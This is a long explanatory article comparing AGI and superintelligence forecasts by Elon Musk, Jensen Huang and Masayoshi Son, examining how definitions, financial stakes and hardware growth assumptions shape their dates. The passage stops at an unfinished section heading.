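# AGI predictions by Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Masayoshi Son and other technology executives

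## What the executives are forecasting, and what they have at stake

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far beyond human ability. Since 2017 the heads of several large technology companies have given dates for one or the other, and in 2026 three of the best known gave dates that are hard to reconcile. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had already arrived. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted superintelligence in about two years. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expected AI to outdo people at digital work by the end of 2027.

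Musk, Huang and Son do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Huang said it had already been achieved, while Musk was still waiting for AI to master work done at a screen, and much of that gap comes from their definitions. Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed an unusual test for AGI, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Few AI researchers accept that test, according to Kahn (2026) in the Fortune article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* They do not agree on a better one either.

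### Three ways to define AGI

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, arrived at it independently in the early 2000s, when the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and others were preparing a book and wanted a name to distinguish their ambitions from programs built for a single task. Legg has since described AGI as an artificial agent able to do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can. Kahn points out that this definition doesn't specify which things, or whether "people" means the average person, the cleverest person, or the best expert in each field.

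OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to steer them, while "most" allows for failures, perhaps many. The definition doesn't specify how to add up work, though, and counting tasks may give a different result from counting wages. The result also depends heavily on whether the total includes work that needs a body, such as nursing, building and cooking. The Information reported in 2024 that a later contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied AGI to technology capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits.

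A second approach, which Huang favored before 2026, is to give AI the tests that people take and see whether it passes. Exams have pass marks, so this is probably the easiest definition to apply. Its long-standing weakness is that passing a test may not show broader ability. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if a judge reading a typed conversation could not tell it from a person. Eliza, a chatbot of the mid-1960s that mostly turned its users' remarks back into questions, fooled some of them, and Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014, but neither program could do much else.

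The machine learning researcher François Chollet has a different complaint about tests of knowledge, which is that a high mark may only reflect what the system already knows. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. His ARC-AGI puzzles therefore show a few grids of colored cells changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. In the third version, released in March 2026, the solver explores an unfamiliar interactive environment and has to discover the goals as well.

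The most demanding definition of AGI covers the full range of human cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. It proposes testing AI on all ten against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to reach the human median in every one. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had published a similar scheme. Its ten domains come from a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and its standard is a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on this test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the systems of December 2026.

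The DeepMind rule is strict because strength in one faculty cannot make up for weakness in another. A system that performs at twice the human median in nine faculties and at half the median in the tenth would fail, even though its average is 1.85 times the median. The DeepMind researchers call such profiles "jagged" and found them typical of the models available in early 2026.

The three definitions can disagree about the same system. One could, for example, pass every law, medical and engineering exam and write good software unaided, yet forget within days what a colleague taught it. It would be AGI under the exam definition but not under DeepMind's, however high its other scores. Whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on how much paid work requires learning on the job, and on whether employers could rearrange that work to remove the requirement. Two people could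 therefore agree on every fact about this system and still give dates for AGI that are years apart.

Superintelligence is no better defined. Kahn describes it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Musk uses that target too, along with a nearer one, AI smarter than any one person. SoftBank Group's Japanese-language annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), defines ASI as AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Son has put the multiple at 10,000, though there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, also writes that ASI must work in harmony with human reason and morality and better the lives of all people, so on that reading a machine could be far more intelligent than all humans combined and still not qualify.

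### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it specifies an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event happened. A stated probability makes it more useful. Many of the executives' predictions lack at least one of these.

At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2026, Son predicted that superintelligence would eventually add at least 10% to global GDP, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026). This forecast is vague. It has no deadline, so there will never be a year when we can say it has failed. It also doesn't specify a baseline for the 10%. If Son meant 10% more than the world would have produced without superintelligence, nobody will ever be able to observe that baseline.

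Three weeks later Son was more definite, giving both a date and a number. Ono (2026), in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*, quotes him as saying that in 2040 "approximately 20% of the world's GDP will be replaced by AI-related ...". Checking this forecast would still require deciding which industries are AI-related, and if nearly every company uses AI by then, the share could be almost any figure depending on that decision.

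Nvidia's revenue guidance to investors is a forecast that can actually be checked. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in October. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported revenue of $115.8 billion. The forecast was too low, as the result was about $5.6 billion above the top of its range.

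Nvidia gave a range but no probability. One miss means little if the forecaster claimed only a 60% chance, but a reader can score a series of forecasts that state probabilities. The usual rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36; lower totals are better. An executive who says that AGI "will" arrive by a certain year gives no probability, so the reader must either treat "will" as 100%, which is harsh, or guess how much doubt the executive has.

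### Nvidia

Huang founded Nvidia with two partners, has run it for 33 years and owns a few percent of its shares. The company designs the chips on which most large AI models train and run. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, it took in $96.2 billion, a little over twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $89.0 billion of that, or 92.5%. Net income was $59.7 billion.

Customers order these chips in advance, so they buy more when they expect people to use more AI soon. Nvidia is also helping to finance AI infrastructure. In the same results, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms, meant to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital over time, subject to final agreements. Nvidia also gains when the companies it has invested in rise in value. It booked $23.7 billion of gains on equity holdings in the first half of its financial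 year, and its non-marketable securities, which include stakes in private companies, grew from $22.3 billion in January to $51.2 billion in July.

### SoftBank

Son is SoftBank's founder, chief executive and largest shareholder. SoftBank is mainly a holding company that controls the chip designer Arm and a Japanese telecoms business, and invests in technology companies through its Vision Funds. Its largest AI investment is in OpenAI. Press reports of that investment's size have varied widely because some count money SoftBank had promised and others count only money it had paid. According to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), it had paid $34.6 billion by February 2026 and then committed another $30 billion in three equal payments. It made all three on schedule.

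| Date in 2026 | Paid so far | Committed but unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | $34.6 billion | $30 billion |
| April 1 | $44.6 billion | $20 billion |
| July 1 | $54.6 billion | $10 billion |
| October 1 | $64.6 billion | none |

The Next Web's late-June total of $64.6 billion for SoftBank's investment in OpenAI included $20 billion that SoftBank had not yet paid. Ono's mid-July figure of $34.6 billion left out two payments already made. SoftBank has now paid the full $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%.

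By September 30, before its last payment, SoftBank had put $54.6 billion into OpenAI and valued its stake at $99.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026). These paper gains have dominated SoftBank's investment results. OpenAI accounted for $42.1 billion of the roughly $46 billion that the Vision Funds gained in the year to March 2026, Quartz (2026) reported.

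SoftBank judges itself by net asset value (NAV), the value of its holdings minus its net debt. At the end of March 2026, its OpenAI stake was valued at $79.6 billion, or about ¥12.7 trillion at 160 yen to the dollar. SoftBank Group reported holdings of ¥48.3 trillion and NAV of ¥40.1 trillion for the same date, so the OpenAI stake equaled about 26% of holdings and 32% of NAV.

Three months later, OpenAI's share of SoftBank's NAV was much lower. SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026) reports that NAV had jumped to ¥72.3 trillion by June 30, mostly because the Arm stake had risen from ¥19.1 trillion to ¥49.9 trillion. It does not list OpenAI separately. But SoftBank's valuation of its OpenAI stake rose by $20 billion between March and September, exactly what it paid in over those months. This suggests the stake was worth near $90 billion at the end of June, or about 20% of NAV.

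OpenAI also matters to SoftBank as a basis for borrowing and as a tenant. In August SoftBank borrowed $10 billion in what it calls a loan using OpenAI shares. EconoTimes describes the loan as secured on the shares. Singh (2026) explains more exactly, in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, that the formal collateral is a cash account, but a large fall in the value of the shares can oblige the borrower to add cash or repay. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, expects to build and run an eight-gigawatt data center complex in Ohio under a 20-year lease to OpenAI, and Nvidia has secured space for its chips on the same campus.

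Son has explicitly tied SoftBank's future to artificial superintelligence. He wants the company to be the "No. 1 Platform Provider" for the technology, with leading positions in models, chips, infrastructure and robots. His target for SoftBank's net asset value is ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, almost 14 times the June figure.

### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Musk's AI interests are mainly in two companies, and he is chief executive and largest shareholder of both. One is SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. In February 2026 it bought xAI, the AI company that Musk started in 2023 and merged with the social network X in 2025. SpaceX therefore now owns the Grok chatbot, the data centers behind it and X. Nvidia calls the AI business "SpaceXAI" and says the business will use Nvidia's new Vera processors.

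Tesla remains a separate company, though it agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI. It makes electric cars and is developing self-driving taxis and a humanoid robot, Optimus. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk shares equal to about 12% of the company. To collect all of it, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets that include delivering a million robots and putting a million robotaxis into commercial service.

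## Elon Musk: AI smarter than any person, always a year or two away

Most of Musk's AGI forecasts are about when AI will become smarter than any one person or, later, smarter than all people combined. Since March 2024 he has predicted a date for the first milestone, or for something close to it, at least seven times, each time putting it 11 to 27 months away.

### The forecasts

Musk's first prediction, made in 2017, was for around 2030 to 2040. He was replying to a study that expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2060, as Mehta (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. By July 2020 he had cut this to less than five years. He told the New York Times, in an interview that The Irish Times reprinted as *Elon Musk*, that his work with AI at Tesla had convinced him that machines would soon be "vastly smarter than humans". He said things would then get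 "unstable or weird". In May 2022 he was more cautious and told Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely be here by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) promptly offered to bet against this in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to the Inquirer's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024). He repeated both forecasts in April to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Irish Times (2024) reported that this time he made them conditional on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up. When Tangen asked about AGI, Musk replied that if it meant "smarter than the smartest human", it would come "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's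 *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024). That is a much higher bar than matching people across most cognitive tasks, and "within two years" meant by April 2026.

Musk's farther threshold is less clearly defined. He told Tangen that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years. The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, quoted this in an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and asked what sentient compute was. Compute is the industry's word for computing power, so Musk may have meant that AI hardware would do more thinking in total than all human brains. But Gizmodo quotes a different test from the same period, AI smarter than all humans working together with computers to help them. A few billion mediocre chatbots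 might meet the sentient-compute threshold without meeting this one.

In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person can within a year or two. He said it would probably take three more years to do what all people can do combined, Fortune (2024) reported. That December he wrote on X that AI was increasingly likely to overtake any single human by the end of 2025, a date he had given before. He added that it might overtake all humans by 2027 or 2028, the earliest date he gave for that milestone.

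At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all people combined by 2030 or 2031, according to PPC Land. In July, he told The Economist that AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in "roughly five years"; CEOInterviews.AI's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) is a transcript of the interview.

In August Musk changed his wording, writing in reply to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) points out that this leaves out physical work. In September François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, revisited his 2021 prediction that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20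 years. Musk called the timeline "conservative" and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028. Chollet was describing how scientists would come to depend on computing. Musk's claim is much stronger, though Mehta notes that it isn't clear what beating a field would involve.

| Date | What AI would do | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | Mehta |
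| July 2020 | Be "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | The Irish Times |
| May 2022 | Reach AGI | 2029 | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| March 2024 | Be "smarter than any single human"; be "smarter than all humans combined" | End of 2025; 2029 | The Inquirer |
| April 2024 | Be "smarter than any one human"; exceed all humans in "sentient compute" | Around the end of 2025; April 2029 | Marcus |
| October 2024 | Do anything one person can; do what all people can combined | October 2025 to October 2026; about three years later | Fortune |
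| December 2024 | Overtake any single human; overtake all humans | End of 2025; perhaps 2027 or 2028 | Musk on X |
| October 2025 | Reach AGI with Grok 5 (10% chance) | Release of Grok 5 | Musk on X |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human; be smarter than all humanity | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest; 2030 or 2031 | PPC Land |
| July 2026 | Exceed "the sum of human intelligence" | About July 2031 | CEOInterviews.AI |
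| August 2026 | Do "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Free Press Journal |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027 or 2028 | Mehta |

### Grok 5

Musk has also tied AGI to a product. In September 2025 he wrote that xAI now had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, the next major version of its chatbot, and that he had never thought so before. TechRadar expected the release by the end of that year (*Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*, 2025). The Independent presented the chance as a certainty in its headline, *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI*.

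In October 2025 Musk put the chance of xAI's Grok 5 achieving AGI at 10% and rising, one of his few forecasts with a probability attached. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his prediction, which he had been making since March 2024, that AI smarter than any human would probably exist by the end of 2025. If he still believed this, he must have expected a rival to build it, or meant something else by AGI.

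Grok 5 did not come out in 2025. The company's flagship in August 2026 was Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, Musk replied that it would be Grok 5, this time without giving odds. If Grok 5 falls short, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 under Brier's scoring rule, while a flat "will", read as 100%, scores 1, the worst possible score.

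### Hardware times software

Musk justifies these dates by arguing that gains in hardware and software multiply each other. In April 2024 he said the AI hardware coming online was increasing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, with "many, many software breakthroughs" on top. For example, if hardware grows tenfold and better software gets three times as much out of each chip, the combined gain is thirtyfold. He made much the same case at Davos, where he named electricity as the biggest obstacle, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026).

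This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require knowing exactly how much computing power it takes to match a human mind. Human intelligence stays about the same while machines improve, so steady growth should eventually carry machines past people. If computing power grows tenfold a year, underestimating the hardware needed by a factor of 100 would make the predicted date only two years too early.

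Musk's growth rate was too high. Tenfold growth in nine months is about 21-fold a year, and tenfold in six months is 100-fold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, the last full year before Musk spoke to Tangen, it grew roughly sixfold. At the rate since 2024, it doubles about every nine months, whereas Musk said it rose tenfold in that time. Over the 27 months from April 2024 to July 2026, doubling every nine months gives eight times as much new hardware, while growing tenfold every nine months would have given a thousand times as much.

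Another Epoch AI figure is closer to Musk's. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates how much work all the chips sold to date could do running AI agents. This capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at it. That is still less than half of Musk's lowest figure, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, software would have to improve fourfold a year for the two together to reach tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold improvement a year. Its data stop in 2023, and software progress may have sped up since. On these numbers, hardware and software together grow about sevenfold a year, whereas Musk claimed at least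 tenfold for hardware alone.

Slower growth also lengthens the delay caused by underestimating the hardware needed. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the delay is five years at 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with two years at tenfold. Changing only the hardware growth rate in Musk's April 2024 forecast gives a rough idea of the effect. He expected AI to cross the nearer threshold in about 21 months. At tenfold a year, hardware would have grown 56-fold by then. At 2.5-fold a year, the same growth takes about 53 months, which moves the date to the second half of 2028. If he was counting on tenfold growth every nine months, the date moves to early 2030. Musk never said how much hardware would be enough, so neither date is a real forecast, but a reader could accept the rest of his reasoning and still arrive at a date years later than his.

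Musk has a partial defense, because he made the April 2024 forecast conditional on the supply of hardware and electricity. But he didn't say how much of either would be enough, so nobody can tell whether the condition was met.

### How far the dates have moved

Slippage is how much later the new forecast date is than the old one, divided by the time between the two forecasts. A slippage of 0 means the date didn't change, and a slippage of 1 means the event is still forecast to be as far away as before.

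Musk's slippage for the farther threshold is 1. "Five years" meant April 2029 when he spoke to Tangen and July 2031 when he spoke to The Economist, so his predicted date moved 27 months in 27 months. If the count starts in December 2024, when he thought 2027 or 2028 possible, the date moved 31 to 43 months in 19 months, a slippage of roughly 1.6 to 2.3.

Musk's date for the nearer threshold, AI smarter than any person, has slipped slightly less. In April 2024 it was the end of 2025, 21 months away, and in August 2026 it was the end of 2027, 16 months away. The date moved 24 months later over about 29 months, or roughly 0.8 months for each month that passed. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2034, although two predictions are too few to establish a trend.

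Musk also changed the target between those two forecasts, from AI "smarter than any one human" to AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. The first kind of AI might still lose to a specialist at a few things, but the August forecast would be wrong if skilled people still won at a single screen-based task. That makes it harder to meet and easier to check, though leaving out physical work makes it less demanding. In January he had also named 2027 as his latest date, so the August forecast falls within a range he had already given.

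Over a longer period, Musk's predicted dates moved earlier. Mehta writes that Musk's timeline keeps shrinking, which is broadly true from 2017 to 2024. In 2017 he predicted 2030 to 2040, and in 2024 he predicted the end of 2025. Mehta says the Davos forecast continues this trend, but at Davos Musk put the nearer threshold a year later than he had in 2024.

### Unanswered bets and driverless cars

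Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's forecasts from April 2024 and August 2026 and concludes that Musk "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. He blames reporters for repeating the new predictions without looking up the old ones. He also thinks Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices.

Salesmanship probably isn't the whole explanation for Musk's very early dates. When he made the July 2020 forecast, he had left OpenAI and had not yet founded xAI. He may have hoped to promote Tesla's AI work, but he gave the date as part of a warning that clever people were underestimating AI, and his main message at the time was that AI was dangerous.

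Marcus has tried several times to get Musk to bet. In 2022 he offered to bet $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and others raised the stake to $500,000. In April 2024 he offered to bet $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million bet after the August 2026 forecast. Musk did not respond to either million-dollar offer.

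His silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own dates. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he briefly became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, so a million dollars is trivial to him. But Musk and Marcus would have had to agree on what "smarter than any one human" means and who would judge it, and Musk has never specified either. If Musk had taken the 2022 bet, Marcus could still lose it, because it would have run until 2029.

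Marcus's other evidence is Musk's record on self-driving cars. In 2015 Musk said truly autonomous cars were two years away, according to techlife.app's account of Marcus's objections. At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that the promised taxis still weren't here. His hardware projects have also run late. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, points out that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late and that SpaceX's flight to Mars had slipped from 2024 to 2029.

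Tesla opened a small paid taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising in each car. In April 2026 the company was still testing robotaxis in the city, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (Phillips, 2026). It also had 1.1 million subscribers to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, 38% more than a year earlier. Tesla took about ten years to do what Musk had expected in two, and even then only on a small scale.

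A forecast that misses its date can still be right about direction. Tesla did build a robotaxi, though later than Musk predicted, and he may likewise turn out to be right about AGI. His 2017 forecast of 2030 to 2040 was decades earlier than the one in the study he was responding to. Researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to his. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023 and found that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Musk's 2017 forecast, his oldest and least dramatic, may prove to be his most accurate. The Economist also thinks his predictions are worth taking seriously, but mainly because he has the power to shape the future, though that power doesn't show that he predicts it well.

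How much credit Musk deserves for being right about the direction of AI depends on how someone would have used his forecasts. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI at all would have done well to listen to him in 2017. But a Tesla buyer who paid in advance for self-driving in 2016, expecting to use it within a year or two, needed him to be right about the date.

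## Jensen Huang and Masayoshi Son: how the definition sets the date

Musk has mostly changed the date of his prediction and not what he is predicting, while Huang has mostly changed what he counts as AGI. In 2023 and 2024, Huang expected AGI in about five years. In 2026 he said three times that it had arrived, at least in part, but he never used his original test. Son has changed both what he predicts and when he expects it, and he now says that one of the dates he gave publicly was not the one he believed.

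### Huang's exam test

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2023, Huang defined AGI as software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human". He expected it within five years, according to Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats*.

At Stanford University on March 1, 2024, Huang again said five years but described a harder test. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would do well on "every single test that you can possibly imagine". AI could already pass the bar exam but still struggled with specialist medical exams such as gastroenterology. Later that month, Huang suggested to reporters a pass mark of "eight percent better than most people" on bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests or pre-med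 exams, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*.

An AI could pass "a whole bunch" of tests while failing some, but a single failure would mean it had not passed "every single test", and people can always write new ones. Chollet, for example, has released two more versions of his ARC-AGI puzzles since the first. At Stanford, Huang suggested a solution when he spoke of writing the list of tests first and then putting it in front of the computer science industry. If the list had been fixed in March 2024, his forecast would have been one of the easiest to check of any executive's, but he left others to write it.

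Huang gave a date only for the exam definition. He said at Stanford that AGI by other definitions might be much further away, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work and engineers need a defined goal. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), an account of the talk by its host, SIEPR, adds that he wasn't sure AI would be able to mimic the human mind.

### Fridman's billion-dollar company

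Two years later, in March 2026, Huang accepted a different test. Lex Fridman agreed with him that the date of AGI depends on the definition, then proposed one he called "ridiculous". AGI would be an AI that could do Huang's job, which Fridman described as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. The AI would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and manage a team of "some agents, some humans". Fridman asked whether this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI."

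Huang interpreted the definition loosely. While Fridman was still describing the company, Huang asked whether it had to be "a good one". Afterwards he pointed out, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent creating a simple app that a few billion people would pay 50 cents each to use, and that would go out of business soon after. He said most websites of the dot-com era were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now build.

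At 50 cents each, the app would need two billion customers, about a quarter of the world's population, to take in $1 billion. With 200 million customers, it could still be worth $1 billion if investors valued it at ten times its revenue. But when Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said only that it was "possible". The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that it was still "a hypothetical" in September. Luria was waiting to see one person build a billion-dollar business with an AI model, or an agent do it alone.

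Even a real example might not prove much. Huang expected the hit to come "out of the blue" and admitted that he couldn't have predicted the dot-com successes either. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of taking off, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, even if none of them knew how to build a company. Fridman's test would be more convincing if the same agent had to pass it twice.

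Huang then added that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent". Fridman had started by asking about an AI that could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. Huang came close to answering no to that question, though he had said yes to the billion-dollar version.

He also told Fridman that Nvidia would employ more software engineers in future, because their job is to solve problems and coding is only one of their tasks. He cited radiology, saying that AI had become better than people at reading scans around 2020, yet the number of radiologists had grown. This is a reasonable argument about employment, but it fits badly with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. If AI could do everything a radiologist does, better and more cheaply, hospitals would have little reason to hire more of them. Huang seems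 to have had in mind an AGI that does many tasks well but can't do most whole jobs.

### From "senseless" to "arrived"

He said almost exactly that on August 26, when Nvidia reported its results. The analyst Ben Reitzes said OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year, and asked what would happen to demand for chips once it did and AI could improve itself. Huang expected demand to rise further. "For many tasks", he said, "we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". According to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said the important things for the industry were that AI was doing useful work, that its output was profitable and that more computing power would bring more profit.

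AGI "for many tasks" is close to a contradiction, since the G stands for general. Chess programs have played better than any person since the 1990s, but excelling at one task, or even many, doesn't make a system general until those tasks cover most of what people can do. Huang didn't say how many tasks he meant.

Eleven days later, on September 6, Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes the whole post, in which Huang also noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming online. The post didn't define AGI, and Roytburg points out that Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar company. The headline of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* sums up a common reaction.

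Huang had in effect replaced his 2024 forecast. If he had thought that AI now did well on every human test, he could have claimed to be right two and a half years early, but he cited no exam in March, August or September. The forecast is still open until March 2029, and whoever scores it should use exam results rather than his declarations. His other 2024 remark, that engineers need a defined goal, is harder to reconcile with the September post, in which he announced that the industry had reached a goal he did not define.

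Critics of the post used stricter definitions, some of them too strict. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a ten-point list meant to show what a well-educated adult can do. It includes learning a new video game within hours, which is fair. But it also includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates, so he doesn't need to define it. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today, so faster expected growth should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth raises real rates by one point. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centers, but he told Roytburg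 that Astra had added little. Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong. Rates are also a poor test of Huang's claim to Fridman, because an AI that produced one short-lived hit app would hardly affect growth.

Huang's interview with Fridman offers another way to read the post. He said he spends months or years shaping the "belief system" of his employees and partners, so that when he announces something, they wonder what took him so long. He also said much of Nvidia's annual conference is about "manifesting a future". He was talking about products and company strategy, but what Nvidia's customers believe about AGI also affects how many chips they order.

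### Son's earlier and earlier dates

Son's forecasts have moved in the opposite direction from Musk's recent ones. In February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 years. Fortune reported his prediction that by then a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the human average, and even shoes would have more computing power than a person.

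In October 2023 Son predicted AGI in less than ten years. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he also expected AI to be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030. The second forecast is for more capable AI at an earlier date, so if he believed it, he must have expected AGI by 2030 as well.

Son first clearly separated AGI from superintelligence at SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024. Quartz reported that he expected AGI, which would be one to ten times as smart as people, in three to five years, and superintelligence, which would be 10,000 times as smart, in ten. Son was much more interested in superintelligence. He said that AI that could not outsmart people would give them no reason to change how they live, and that he believed he had been born to make superintelligence happen.

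That October, The Japan Times reported that Son expected AGI within two to three years. The midpoint of his range was 14 months earlier than it had been less than four months before. Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* reported that in February 2025 he shortened the time again, to much less than two years, and said large Japanese corporations would be the first to use AGI.

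Son made that forecast at a sales event in Tokyo, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched a joint venture to sell AI agents to Japanese companies. Son told the audience that the companies represented there accounted for about half of Japan's GDP (SoftBank, 2025). Executives who believed the forecast had a good reason to sign up quickly. By December 2026, 22 months had passed, so the forecast can be right only if AGI has already existed for some time.

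| Date | What Son expected | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | AI exceeds human intelligence, with 1,000 times the average IQ | 2047 | Fortune |
| October 2023 | AGI; AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity | October 2033; 2030 | Taylor |
| June 2024 | AGI, one to ten times as smart as people; superintelligence, 10,000 times as smart | June 2027 to June 2029; June 2034 | Quartz |
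| October 2024 | AGI | October 2026 to October 2027 | The Japan Times |
| February 2025 | AGI | Well before February 2027 | Axios |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence, "exponentially smarter than all of us" | June 2028 | Quartz |

### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

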